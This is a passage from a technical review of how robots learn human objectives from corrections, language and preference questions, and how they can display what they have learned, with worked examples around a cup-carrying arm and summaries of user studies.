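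To react quickly enough, the robot keeps a single best guess of the weights instead of a belief. In a simulation small enough for Losey and colleagues to run both versions, the best guess did only slightly worse, with a normalised regret of 0.62 compared with 0.55 for the belief. But a best guess doesn't record how much evidence supports it. Under this rule, the tenth push moves the weights as easily as the first, so a late mistake does as much damage as an early one.

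The arm in these experiments also pushes back slightly, which works as a simple display of the robot's estimate. Losey and colleagues kept this resistance on purpose, because without it people cannot easily feel where the arm is planning to go and do not know whether to push again.

The update treats each push as a separate piece of evidence, although people may use several pushes to make one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the method to interpret connected pushes together.

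Pushing too hard can also mislead the robot by making its update overshoot. Xie and colleagues avoid this by using only the direction of a correction, such as "left" or "right". Their robot learns a safety limit instead of a reward function, and each correction rules out some of the limits it was considering. The method is guaranteed either to succeed within a bounded number of corrections or to report that the robot can't represent the correct limit. In two simulation games and a water-pouring task with a real arm, the robot needed only tens of corrections. The guarantee relies on people pointing towards safer behaviour. A mistaken "left" could rule out the correct limit, whereas a Bayesian robot would only consider that limit less likely.

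### Learning from words and moved objects

A person can use words to tell the robot about a feature missing from its model, such as tilt in the cup task, but can't do this with a choice or a push.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method called FLEX, in which a person watches the robot's planned trajectory and types a correction. FLEX asks a language model for the set of features that best explains the correction, instead of calculating the likelihood that someone would say those words given the features that matter to them and the features the robot already has. The model first adds a feature if none of the existing ones covers the complaint. It then broadens features that are too specific, so that "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" also protects a phone. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant.

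The person's words change only the list of features. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations, so FLEX ignores part of a sentence like "stay even further away from the laptop".

In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored only 0.59 in two of them. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list in a single request gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99. The experiments used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, so a single request might work more reliably with a newer model.

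Twelve people then gave five corrections in a row in simulation with each of three methods: FLEX, the method that only adds features, and one that starts from a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding method on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended consequences (p = 0.047). Against the removing method, only the difference in understanding intent was significant (p = 0.031). In a separate test, FLEX again learned the intended reward function from the participants' sentences combined with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

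The study shows that FLEX can handle sentences people write themselves, but the preferences behind them were easy to guess. The researchers assigned participants preferences that most people would have anyway, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone cares only about the laptop, the robot could end up avoiding every device in the room.

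A person can also correct the robot by changing its surroundings instead of its motion. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) starts from the ambiguity of dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have wanted any of these changes. In the paper's method, the robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects around in extended reality until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, the correction can only be about the object that was moved.

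The robot turns the edit into a feature by comparing earlier and later versions of the scene. It uses the two-option choice model from the start of this section, the *Bradley–Terry model*, to train a neural network so that the feature's value falls steadily as the scene improves.

In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to an irrelevant cup. When the corrections moved the robot's arm, all the networks learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood, rather than the laptop specifically. When the corrections moved the laptop, a network that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the right feature, but two networks that had to infer the relations between objects learned to avoid too large an area.

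The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would do this. An edit can also be ambiguous, because it identifies the object but not always what was wrong with its position. For example, moving a laptop out of the arm's way may also move it farther from a glass of water.

### Pushes that change more than the person meant

Robot arms have many joints, so people rarely manage to change one feature without disturbing others. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The robot learned both changes, and the person had to use later pushes to undo the unwanted one.

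The remedy, which Bajcsy and co-authors first published in 2018, is to learn about one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes the distance to the table by 0.3 and the tilt of the cup by 0.1, the robot updates only the weight for distance to the table. In the simulation, this reduced the average number of time steps on which the clumsy person had to intervene from 5.24 to 3.56. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules performed the same.

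Twelve people then tested both rules on a real arm carrying a cup to a table. In one task the robot held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers showed participants the trajectory to teach, so the correct weights were known. They also told participants which rule the robot was using.

When both features were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the correct ones. It also led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported having to undo less. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule did better on the angle of the cup but significantly worse on its height, the feature people were trying to correct. This is possibly because the rule learns nothing about height from a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it. Neither rule saved people significant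 time or effort.

The one-at-a-time rule therefore helped most when people had several things to fix. This is a little surprising because the rule assumes each push is about a single feature, but people can fix several features by using a separate push for each.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

Choosing the feature that changed most doesn't help if the feature the person cares about is missing from the robot's list. The robot will still attribute the correction to a feature on the list. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between an agent's assumptions and the facts *misspecification*.

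Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β afresh for each correction instead of fixing it in advance. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest one, k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. If height is the robot's only feature and someone pushes straight down, u and u* are nearly the same and β is high. If they push mostly sideways, most of the effort doesn't change the height, so β is low. The robot then calculates the probability that one of its features explains the push, and makes a smaller update when that probability is lower. If the probability is zero, it leaves the weights unchanged.

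The researchers recorded single corrections from twelve people and varied which features the robot knew about. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person had corrected (p = 0.0017). Another twelve people then taught a real robot arm, once with a fixed β and once with an estimated one. Estimating β significantly reduced regret when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001), and the two versions performed almost identically when it had the feature (p = 0.9991).

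Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not feel that the robot understood them any better. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing but doesn't learn the right one either, and it may look as if it never noticed the push. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot could stop and ask the person what they meant. This seems better in a two-way exchange, but the study did not test it.

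A low β also doesn't show why the correction fitted badly. The person may care about something the robot's model leaves out, or may have pushed clumsily. When twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The best trajectory by the robot's definition drops straight to table height and stays there, so sensible demonstrations looked like noise. The robot identified the right objective only after combining all twelve people's demonstrations.

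The opposite error is harder to detect. In another task, the twelve people guided the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high confidence, that the laptop was what mattered. An estimate of β can reveal only errors that the known features fail to explain.

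### When the model of the person is wrong

Even with the right features, the robot can misestimate w if people don't choose the way it expects. Suppose it assumes β = 5, but the person has a β of 1 and a true w of 0.8, and so picks route B only 62% of the time. The robot expects someone with w = 0.8 to pick it 92% of the time, so it concludes that w is about 0.53, where route B is only slightly better. More choices between the same two routes won't correct this, because the robot treats the person's mistakes as evidence of a weaker preference.

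People also make systematic mistakes. They tend to overvalue immediate rewards and to overestimate how much control they have over chance events. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including these two, in small decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. They then measured how much probability the robot gave to the true reward function after watching the simulated person act. When the robot assumed the Boltzmann model but the person had a systematic bias, its estimate could end up worse than if it had ignored the person.

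In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The robot assumes they saw both and concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much to them as the large one.

In many cases, the robot did much better when it knew the type of bias but not its strength than when it used the Boltzmann assumption. Even the wrong mathematical model of short-sightedness was better than no model of it.

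In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how accurate a robot's model of human behavior needs to be. They first show that, when actions are continuous, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the robot to an estimate whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a hypothetical person who matches the model everywhere except in tiny regions around the actions the robot happened to observe, and real people are unlikely to deviate in exactly those places.

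Their second result rules out such cases with an extra assumption. Roughly, once a person has come to like one option less as its rival's reward grows, further growth in that reward never makes them like it more. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The error then has a limit:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

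D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the real person and the model act, on average, in the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving D halves the limit, so a better model of the person gives a stronger guarantee about what the robot learns. But the assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems. The result also limits the error in the weights rather than the regret, and in some environments a small error in the weights can still lead to very different behaviour.

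Hong and colleagues checked this pattern with simulated biases and with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the robot's model more like the players, its estimate steadily improved. But the "real" person in this test was a single imitation of all ten players combined, and the robot had only one number to learn, so the test gives little evidence of how well the robot would do with any particular player.

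The two papers are more compatible than they first appear. Hong and colleagues' limit is reassuring only when the model is already close to the person's actual behaviour, and many of the biases Chan and colleagues simulated were far from the Boltzmann model. The papers also use different measures, since Hong and colleagues measure how far a single best guess is from the truth, while Chan and colleagues use a score that heavily penalises being confident and wrong. Both study demonstrations, so applying their results to corrections given as pushes or sentences involves some guesswork.

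Chan and colleagues also found that a robot can learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour if it models the irrationality correctly. In the cup task, for example, a perfectly rational person picks route B whenever w is above about 0.47, so people with w = 0.5 and w = 0.8 make identical choices and the robot cannot tell them apart. With β = 5, the person with w = 0.5 mistakenly picks A far more often than the person with w = 0.8, so the robot can distinguish them after enough choices.

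Seven of the eight departures from rationality had this effect at some strength. It also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. One bit of information settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so identifying one of four equally likely reward functions takes two bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward function was, which revealed less than 0.01 bits about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which revealed about one bit.

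Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but they did not test this with real people. The robot would have to know about the training. In the same driving task, a robot that assumed the Boltzmann model learned much less from short-sighted drivers than one that knew how the drivers planned.

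## Ways of showing an objective and what people understand from them

In the cup task, one correct choice of route B raised the robot's average estimate of w, the weight on closeness, from 0.50 to 0.65. Suppose the robot now uses 0.65 as its best guess, leaving a weight of 0.35 on time, and routes A, B and C are all open. Their rewards are then −0.62, −0.345 and −0.365, so the robot would take route B. The robot could show its estimate in at least six ways, most of which would look the same for other values of w.

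| Form of display | What the robot shows | Values of w that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed weights | "Closeness 0.65, time 0.35" | 0.65 only |
| Ranked features | "Closeness matters most, then time" | above 0.5 |
| Feature attribution for one choice | Compared with route A, route B gains 0.52 on closeness and loses 0.245 on time | 0.65 only, if the person knows how both routes score |
| Example behaviour | The robot traces route B | above 0.625 |
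| Contrast | The robot traces route B, then route C, which it would take if w were 0.5 | above 0.625 |
| Sentence | "I'll stay away from the laptop even if it takes longer" | no exact range |

Listed weights are the best display by this count, but the count assumes that people can work out what the weights lead to. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) doubt that people can do this when there are many features, or when a feature is hard to define, such as a driver's aggressiveness. They cite an experiment by Sukkerd and co-authors suggesting that people understand a robot better when examples of its behaviour accompany the numbers. Weights also depend on the scale used for each feature. If the cup robot scored time from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same preferences would give time a tenth of the weight, making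 it look unimportant.

A ranking is easier to read but can lead people to expect the wrong route. If w were 0.48, time would rank first, but if only routes A and B were open, the robot would still take B, the slower one. The routes differ slightly more in closeness than in time, which outweighs the small difference in the weights.

Feature attributions explain a single decision, so their size depends on the routes as well as the weights. Between routes B and C, the same robot gains 0.195 on closeness and loses 0.175 on time. Someone who saw only that comparison might conclude that the robot cares about both equally. *Reward decomposition*, a related display, shows how much reward of each type the agent expects. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested it with 124 people trying to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. The experiment also used saliency maps, which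 highlight the parts of the screen that most influence the agent. Only people who saw both displays understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cautions that saliency maps come from a separate step after training and may not reflect how the agent decides, whereas the decomposition is part of the model the agent uses to decide.

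Example behaviour shows what the weights lead to, but the viewer has to imagine what the robot might have done instead. A contrast supplies an alternative, and *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies this idea to learned reward functions. The alternative has to show different behaviour, though. A robot with w = 0.9 would also take route B, so comparing the two would show the same route twice.

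*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared explanation formats for people working with agents and found benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. These shortcomings are a problem for designers who want a robot to show its uncertainty, since a confidence score is the obvious way to do it.

Sentences can name a feature in words the person already uses, but they are vague about amounts. They may also describe a plan without the reasons for it. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people used what a warehouse robot told them to predict its plan, which was to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Someone could predict the plan correctly and still not know why the robot was collecting those objects. With a language model, the stated goal may also not be the one behind its behaviour.

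Some people also prefer an example to a sentence when they have something to correct. In the coffee-cup study by Merker and colleagues, those who preferred to watch the robot often described its motion as something concrete to repair. One found it easier to teach by the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". The sentences didn't reduce people's workload either, perhaps because everyone still had to guide the arm through the same motion the same number of times.

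### Choosing examples by modelling the viewer

How much a viewer can learn from seeing the robot take route B depends on which other routes were available. If A was the only alternative, w must be above 0.47, and if C was available too, w must be above 0.625. Suppose there is also a route D that keeps well clear of the laptop but is very slow, with 0 for closeness and 1 for time. A robot with w above 0.667 would take D. If the robot takes B when all four routes are available, w must therefore be between 0.625 and 0.667, so the viewer learns almost as much from this one example as from seeing the number itself.

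Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, automate the search for such examples. They treat the viewer as someone doing IRL on the robot:

1. The robot assumes that the viewer knows the features and starts with a belief over possible weights.
2. For each situation it could demonstrate, it works out its own best behaviour.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to predict how seeing that behaviour would change the viewer's belief.
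4. It picks the situation that most increases the viewer's probability for the robot's actual weights.
5. It repeats the process until it has ten examples or no further example would help.

The third step needs a model of how people reason. A viewer who reasons exactly rules out any weights for which the observed behaviour is not the best, and the example with four routes is enough for that viewer. But when w is 0.65, route B beats route D by only 0.005, a difference that nobody watching a robot arm will notice.

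Huang and colleagues therefore tried modelling viewers who reason approximately. These viewers compare what the robot did with what it would have done under other weights, and doubt those weights more if the two are far apart. The distance can be a difference in reward, the physical gap between the two paths, or simply whether the paths follow different broad strategies. The viewer then either rules out all weights beyond some threshold or multiplies their probability by

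exp(−λ × distance)

where λ sets how sharply the probability falls. With the strategy measure both rules give the same result, so there are five distinct models.

The researchers tested them with a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car. Its reward function had five features, including distance from the other car, acceleration and turning, and their weights made the car fairly bold about driving close to others. The algorithm could choose from 21,216 situations. In the informative ones, the car had to merge or deal with a car ahead or a tailgater, and each type allowed two strategies, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it. After watching the examples, 161 people saw six new situations, picked which of four paths the car would take in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence in a wrong answer counted against them.

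The model that assumed an exact viewer chose only one example. The best approximate model, which used physical distance and a threshold, taught people significantly better (p = 0.025), but the researchers picked it as the best after seeing all the results, so the p-value overstates the evidence for it. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Simply showing more examples didn't help, as the correlation between the number of examples and people's scores was only 0.03.

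Models based on differences in reward did worst, though the effect of the distance measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One of these is the Boltzmann model, used here to describe a person watching a robot rather than a person making choices. It may be poor at predicting how people interpret robots, even if it works well enough for interpreting people.

Another 28 people watched eight randomly chosen examples and scored lower than those who saw the best model's examples, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). This was partly because people misread the examples in a way the viewer models had not predicted. Those who saw accurate examples of the car merging in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

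Huang and colleagues then added a rule that the examples must cover every strategy. With this rule, the chosen examples did significantly better than the random ones (p = 0.049), although the difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Covering every strategy with randomly chosen examples did not produce a significant improvement (p = 0.159). The safest reading is that a viewer model and coverage both help a little. For the cup robot, coverage would mean showing one case where it passes close to the laptop and one where it keeps away.

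### Examples that differ from what the viewer expects

Lee and colleagues choose examples based on what the viewer currently expects. They describe a delivery robot for which crossing mud is as bad as taking three extra steps. First it takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, which shows the viewer that avoiding mud is worth at least a two-step detour. The viewer might now expect the robot to take almost any detour to avoid mud. A good second example is a place where the detour would take four extra steps. The robot crosses the mud there, which shows the viewer that there is a limit to how long a detour it will take.

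The algorithm tracks which weights the viewer could still believe in. It samples several of them, works out what a viewer with each would expect the robot to do, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most weights. Standard IRL instead compares the robot's path with one where a single action is changed and the robot continues as well as it can from there. This can produce a path that avoids one patch of mud only to cross another, which no consistent objective would favour and few people would imagine.

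In an experiment with 212 people and three simple games, participants watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. On the hardest layouts, those who had seen examples chosen by the new method found the best path 44% of the time, compared with 37% for the older method. On the easiest layouts they did worse, finding it 83% of the time compared with 90%. Overall, the two methods did not differ significantly, and the new examples took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples were too far from what people expected.

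Their follow-up, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, tests what viewers have learned instead of assuming it. The system represents the viewer's belief as a cloud of possible weights and updates it after each example or test answer. A wrong answer shifts the cloud towards the mistaken weights that would explain it, so the next example can target that mistake.

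The study divided 204 people into three groups, which had the same median number of demonstrations and tests. One group saw only examples chosen in advance. Another also took tests and saw the right answer after each mistake. The third had the full loop, which added further examples and tests after each mistake. When participants later predicted the agent's path in new layouts, their average regret was 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24 respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was significant (p = 0.027), and most of it came from the harder of the two games.

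Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, reports that people's understanding of complicated behaviour seems to reach a ceiling even when teachers combine several of these methods. One possible reason is that the demonstrations show only correct behaviour. Narayan had people look at incorrect demonstrations and correct them. The results suggest that seeing these mistakes and explaining their own reasoning helps people remember how the robot behaves. Participants whose reasoning resembled IRL made the best predictions. This partly supports the usual viewer model, but it also means that some viewers reason differently, and an algorithm that picks examples for an IRL viewer may choose poor ones for them.

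### Measuring understanding and workload

Sanneman and Shah classify reward explanations by the type of information they give, such as direct information about the reward function or *abstractions*, which group related features together. Comparing these types requires a measure of understanding. Sanneman proposed four and tested which were correlated, finding two groups. One group measures *feature alignment*, which is how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the agent's. The other measures *policy alignment*, which is how closely the behaviour that follows from that idea matches the agent's behaviour.

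Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use one measure from each group. For feature alignment, they ask the person to rank the features and then compare every pair:

feature ranking = pairwise comparisons in both rankings / pairwise comparisons in either ranking

Suppose a cup robot also measures tilt. It ranks tilt first, closeness second and time third, while the person believes that closeness comes first, tilt second and time third. The rankings share two comparisons, since both put tilt and closeness above time. They disagree about the order of tilt and closeness, which adds two conflicting comparisons to the total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

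For policy alignment, the person shows the behaviour they think the agent would prefer:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

R is the reward under the agent's actual weights. With w = 0.65 and the original three routes, someone who believes w is 0.5 would pick route C and score 1 − 0.02/0.275 = 0.93. Someone who believes w is 0.9 would pick route B and score 1, even though 0.9 is further from the actual weight. A test of behaviour therefore misses errors in a person's belief about the weights when those errors don't change which of the available routes the person picks.

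Sanneman and Shah's later study, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), compared many types of explanation across reward functions of differing complexity. When reward functions had more features, people had a higher workload and understood less. Direct information about the reward function worked well at every level of complexity, but giving people all or nearly all of it came with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other type except direct information. When there were many features, they also came with a lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

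This finding can be consistent with Narayan's summary of earlier work, in which numerical rewards overwhelmed people when behaviour was complex, because a display can be both informative and tiring. Someone who might manage a full list of weights with nothing else to do probably needs something shorter while cooking dinner. Sanneman's wider set of experiments also varied how many tasks people had to do while receiving an explanation, and the combined results suggest the same trade-off between complete information and workload.

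The 2023 study quantified that trade-off. Each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. The researchers measured each map's *complexity*, the amount of information it kept about the squares, and its *distortion*, the average squared error when someone predicts the rewards from the map. Some maps merged squares with similar rewards. Others merged squares by their horizontal or vertical position, so they could be just as complex but reveal much less about the reward.

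The analysis included 45 people's answers. In a grid with random rewards, understanding fell as distortion rose, with correlations of −0.83 for feature ranking and −0.68 for best demonstration. Workload rose with complexity (0.53). In a grid where the reward declined steadily with distance from one square, the correlations with distortion were −0.97 and −0.63, but the correlation between complexity and workload was not statistically significant (0.23, p = 0.13). In a second experiment, which replaced the squares with colours, distortion no longer predicted performance on the best-demonstration task. The researchers think those maps were too hard to read.

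The correlations were strong partly because participants had only the map to judge from. They read the maps fairly accurately, so a map that grouped the squares badly gave them a wrong idea of the reward. In a two-way exchange, the person can compare the display with their own preferences, but this won't help if the display leaves out the incorrect weight.

### When people misjudge or accept a wrong objective

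People are not very good at telling whether they have understood a display. In the closed-loop study, regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with examples alone, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own understanding (p = 0.41) or how much each step had improved it. In the harder game, people who had tests but no further examples rated the teaching as less usable than those who saw only examples (2.64 out of 5 against 3.21). Lee and co-authors suggest that people find it frustrating when a test exposes a gap in their understanding and no more instruction follows. A designer who relied on these ratings might prefer to show only examples, which would leave such gaps hidden.

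Self-ratings are still somewhat useful. Participants rated their understanding lower for the harder game, and in the 2022 study participants' confidence fell as the test layouts got harder. But people seem better at judging whether a task is difficult than whether a particular way of explaining it has worked. An agent that needs to know whether someone has understood its objective should therefore ask them to predict what it will do next.

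Someone who reads a display correctly may still accept a wrong objective. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a similar problem: whether people can tell when their own feedback has made an agent worse. Participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava. The researchers fixed the scoring in advance, with 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one and −3 for lava. In each of five rounds, the system picked the agent that agreed most with the person's corrections from a pre-trained set and offered it as a replacement. The replacement could score lower than the current agent.

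One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched on the board where they had given their corrections, one on a random board, and one on a board chosen to maximize the difference in score. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even after being warned that updates could make the agent worse. Showing the largest difference made them significantly better at telling whether the feedback had helped, and the benefit was clearest when the agent had got worse.

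Participants judged behaviour, which is not quite the same as noticing an error in a displayed objective. They may also have trusted the update because it came from their own corrections rather than because the agent proposed it. A more direct test would show people an objective with one weight deliberately wrong and count how many object. Spotting the error could well be harder than judging behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025), written for people who design reward functions professionally, treats checking a reward function as no less of a problem than writing one.

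The most helpful display in Solomon and colleagues' study also used information a real agent would not have. The system needed the true scoring to find the board with the largest difference, but in a two-way exchange only the person knows what counts as a better result. The agent can still look for situations where two versions of itself would behave differently, an approach Amitai and Amir proposed for comparing agents.

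The cup robot could do this with its own belief. When A, B and C are the only routes, its average estimate, 0.65, and the value it considers most likely, 0.8, both lead to route B. Once D is available, 0.65 still leads to B but 0.8 leads to D, and the robot can show the person both.

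## Asking questions that also show what the agent has learned

The cup robot can turn its display into a question by tracing routes B and D and asking the person which one they prefer. Choosing what to ask is a form of *active learning*, in which the learner decides what data to collect next. Picking a good question is difficult because the answer should teach the robot something, and the options should also give the person an accurate idea of what the robot already knows.

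### What an answer is worth

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learned a reward function for a simulated car by asking people which of two trajectories they preferred. It used comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or give it a numerical score. The system chose each pair to remove as much volume as possible from the space of reward weights it was still considering. It converged on the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not compose new trajectories for them.

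Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. For a question with two options, volume removal amounts to maximising this score:

score = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability that the person picks the first option, averaged over the robot's belief. The score peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5, so the robot looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict. But answers are also unpredictable when the person has no preference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. The method works in practice because the search for the best question tends to settle on a different question, though that question may still be very hard to answer. For example, a robot that considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

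They replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty from hearing the answer. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in bits. When there are two possible answers, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief works out as

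information gain = H(average p) − average of H(p)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible values of w. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently.

Suppose the cup robot goes back to a probability of 1/3 for each value of w and asks, "A or B?" With β = 5, people with w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 pick B with probabilities of 0.12, 0.56 and 0.92. The average probability is 0.535, which gives the answer an entropy of 0.996 bits. The entropies for the three values of w are 0.527, 0.989 and 0.388, which average 0.634. The information gain is 0.996 − 0.634, or about 0.36 bits. The robot starts with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about w, so one answer removes a little under a quarter of it on average. If β were 1, the same question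 would yield only 0.02 bits.

The two rules give very different rankings once route D, the slow one that keeps well clear of the laptop, is available:

| Question | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A or D? | 0.500 | 0.44 bits |
| A or B? | 0.498 | 0.36 bits |
| B or D? | 0.493 | 0.02 bits |
| A or A? | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Volume removal scores the four questions almost equally, with "A or A?" tied for first. By information gain, "B or D?" is nearly as useless as "A or A?", because none of the three possible people strongly prefers one of those routes to the other. Even the person with w = 0.2, who has the strongest preference, would pick the worse route a third of the time.

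The best question in the table is hard for some people. Routes A and D give a person with w = 0.5 exactly the same reward, so that person can only guess. Information gain favours questions that are easy on average over the robot's belief, so it can choose one that is hard for the person answering. One remedy is to allow "about equal" as a third answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, this consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that the third answer also helped volume removal a great deal, although information gain still converged faster.

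The robot picks one question at a time because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues show that if the robot chooses from a finite set this way, asking three times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains guarantees about 95% of that sequence's information.

Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, which were run with 100 random sets of weights. It reduced wrong answers most among the early questions. Fifteen people then tried both rules in simulated driving and throwing tasks, and twelve tried them with a real robot arm. They answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. In every task they found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005). In the driving and throwing tasks, volume removal produced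 significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart, and people preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

### When the most informative question misleads

Choosing questions by information gain accounts for how people will answer but not for what they will conclude from being asked. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts away dishes. The robot knows it should stack them but is unsure how high above the table to carry them. Its most informative question compares a low path that stacks the dishes with one that stays high throughout and so never stacks them. The large difference in height helps the robot learn how high to carry the dishes, but a person who sees the two paths will think it doesn't know whether to stack them either.

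The same conflict arises in the cup task. Suppose the person has just picked B over A, and all four routes are now available. The robot's probabilities for w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are then 0.07, 0.35 and 0.58. The most informative next question is "A or D?", worth 0.29 bits. But route A is best only for someone with w = 0.2, which the robot now gives a probability of only 0.07. A person who is offered A again right after turning it down may well conclude that the robot ignored their answer.

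To avoid this, the robot needs a model of how people read its questions. The one that Habibian and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. The robot works out what it would do under each set of weights it considers possible, and takes the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those trajectories. This summary, z*, describes what the robot has learned. A small standard deviation means it is sure about that feature.
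2. It calculates the same means and standard deviations for the trajectories in a question.
3. It assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. The probability that a robot with summary z would ask a question is proportional to exp(−distance²), where the distance is between the question's summary and z.
4. It assumes that the person applies Bayes' rule to the last k questions and forgets the earlier ones. The most *revealing* question is the one that leads the person to give z* the highest probability.

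With the beliefs above, the cup robot would take route A, C or D, depending on w. Its closeness would average 0.21 (standard deviation 0.27), and its time would average 0.69 (standard deviation 0.37). Routes C and D together have almost the same summary, with closeness averaging 0.20 (standard deviation 0.20) and time averaging 0.65 (standard deviation 0.35). The table shows how well each question matches the robot's summary, with 1 for a perfect match.

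| Question | Information gain | Match with what the robot has learned |
|---|---|---|
| A or D? | 0.29 bits | 0.89 |
| A or B? | 0.22 bits | 0.85 |
| C or D? | 0.15 bits | 0.99 |
| B or D? | 0.01 bits | 0.83 |

The question "C or D?" offers the two routes the robot estimates the person is most likely to want, but its answer is only about half as useful as the answer to "A or D?".

Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims by choosing the question with the highest value of

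information gain + λ × (the person's probability for z*)

When λ is 0, the robot chooses questions only for the information it will gain, and when λ is very large, it chooses them only for how well the person will understand what it has learned. If we use the match in the table as the person's probability, a λ of 1 selects "A or D?" and a λ of 2 selects "C or D?". The formula adds bits to a probability, so λ has no natural value and designers have to tune it. Habibian and colleagues suggest starting at 1.

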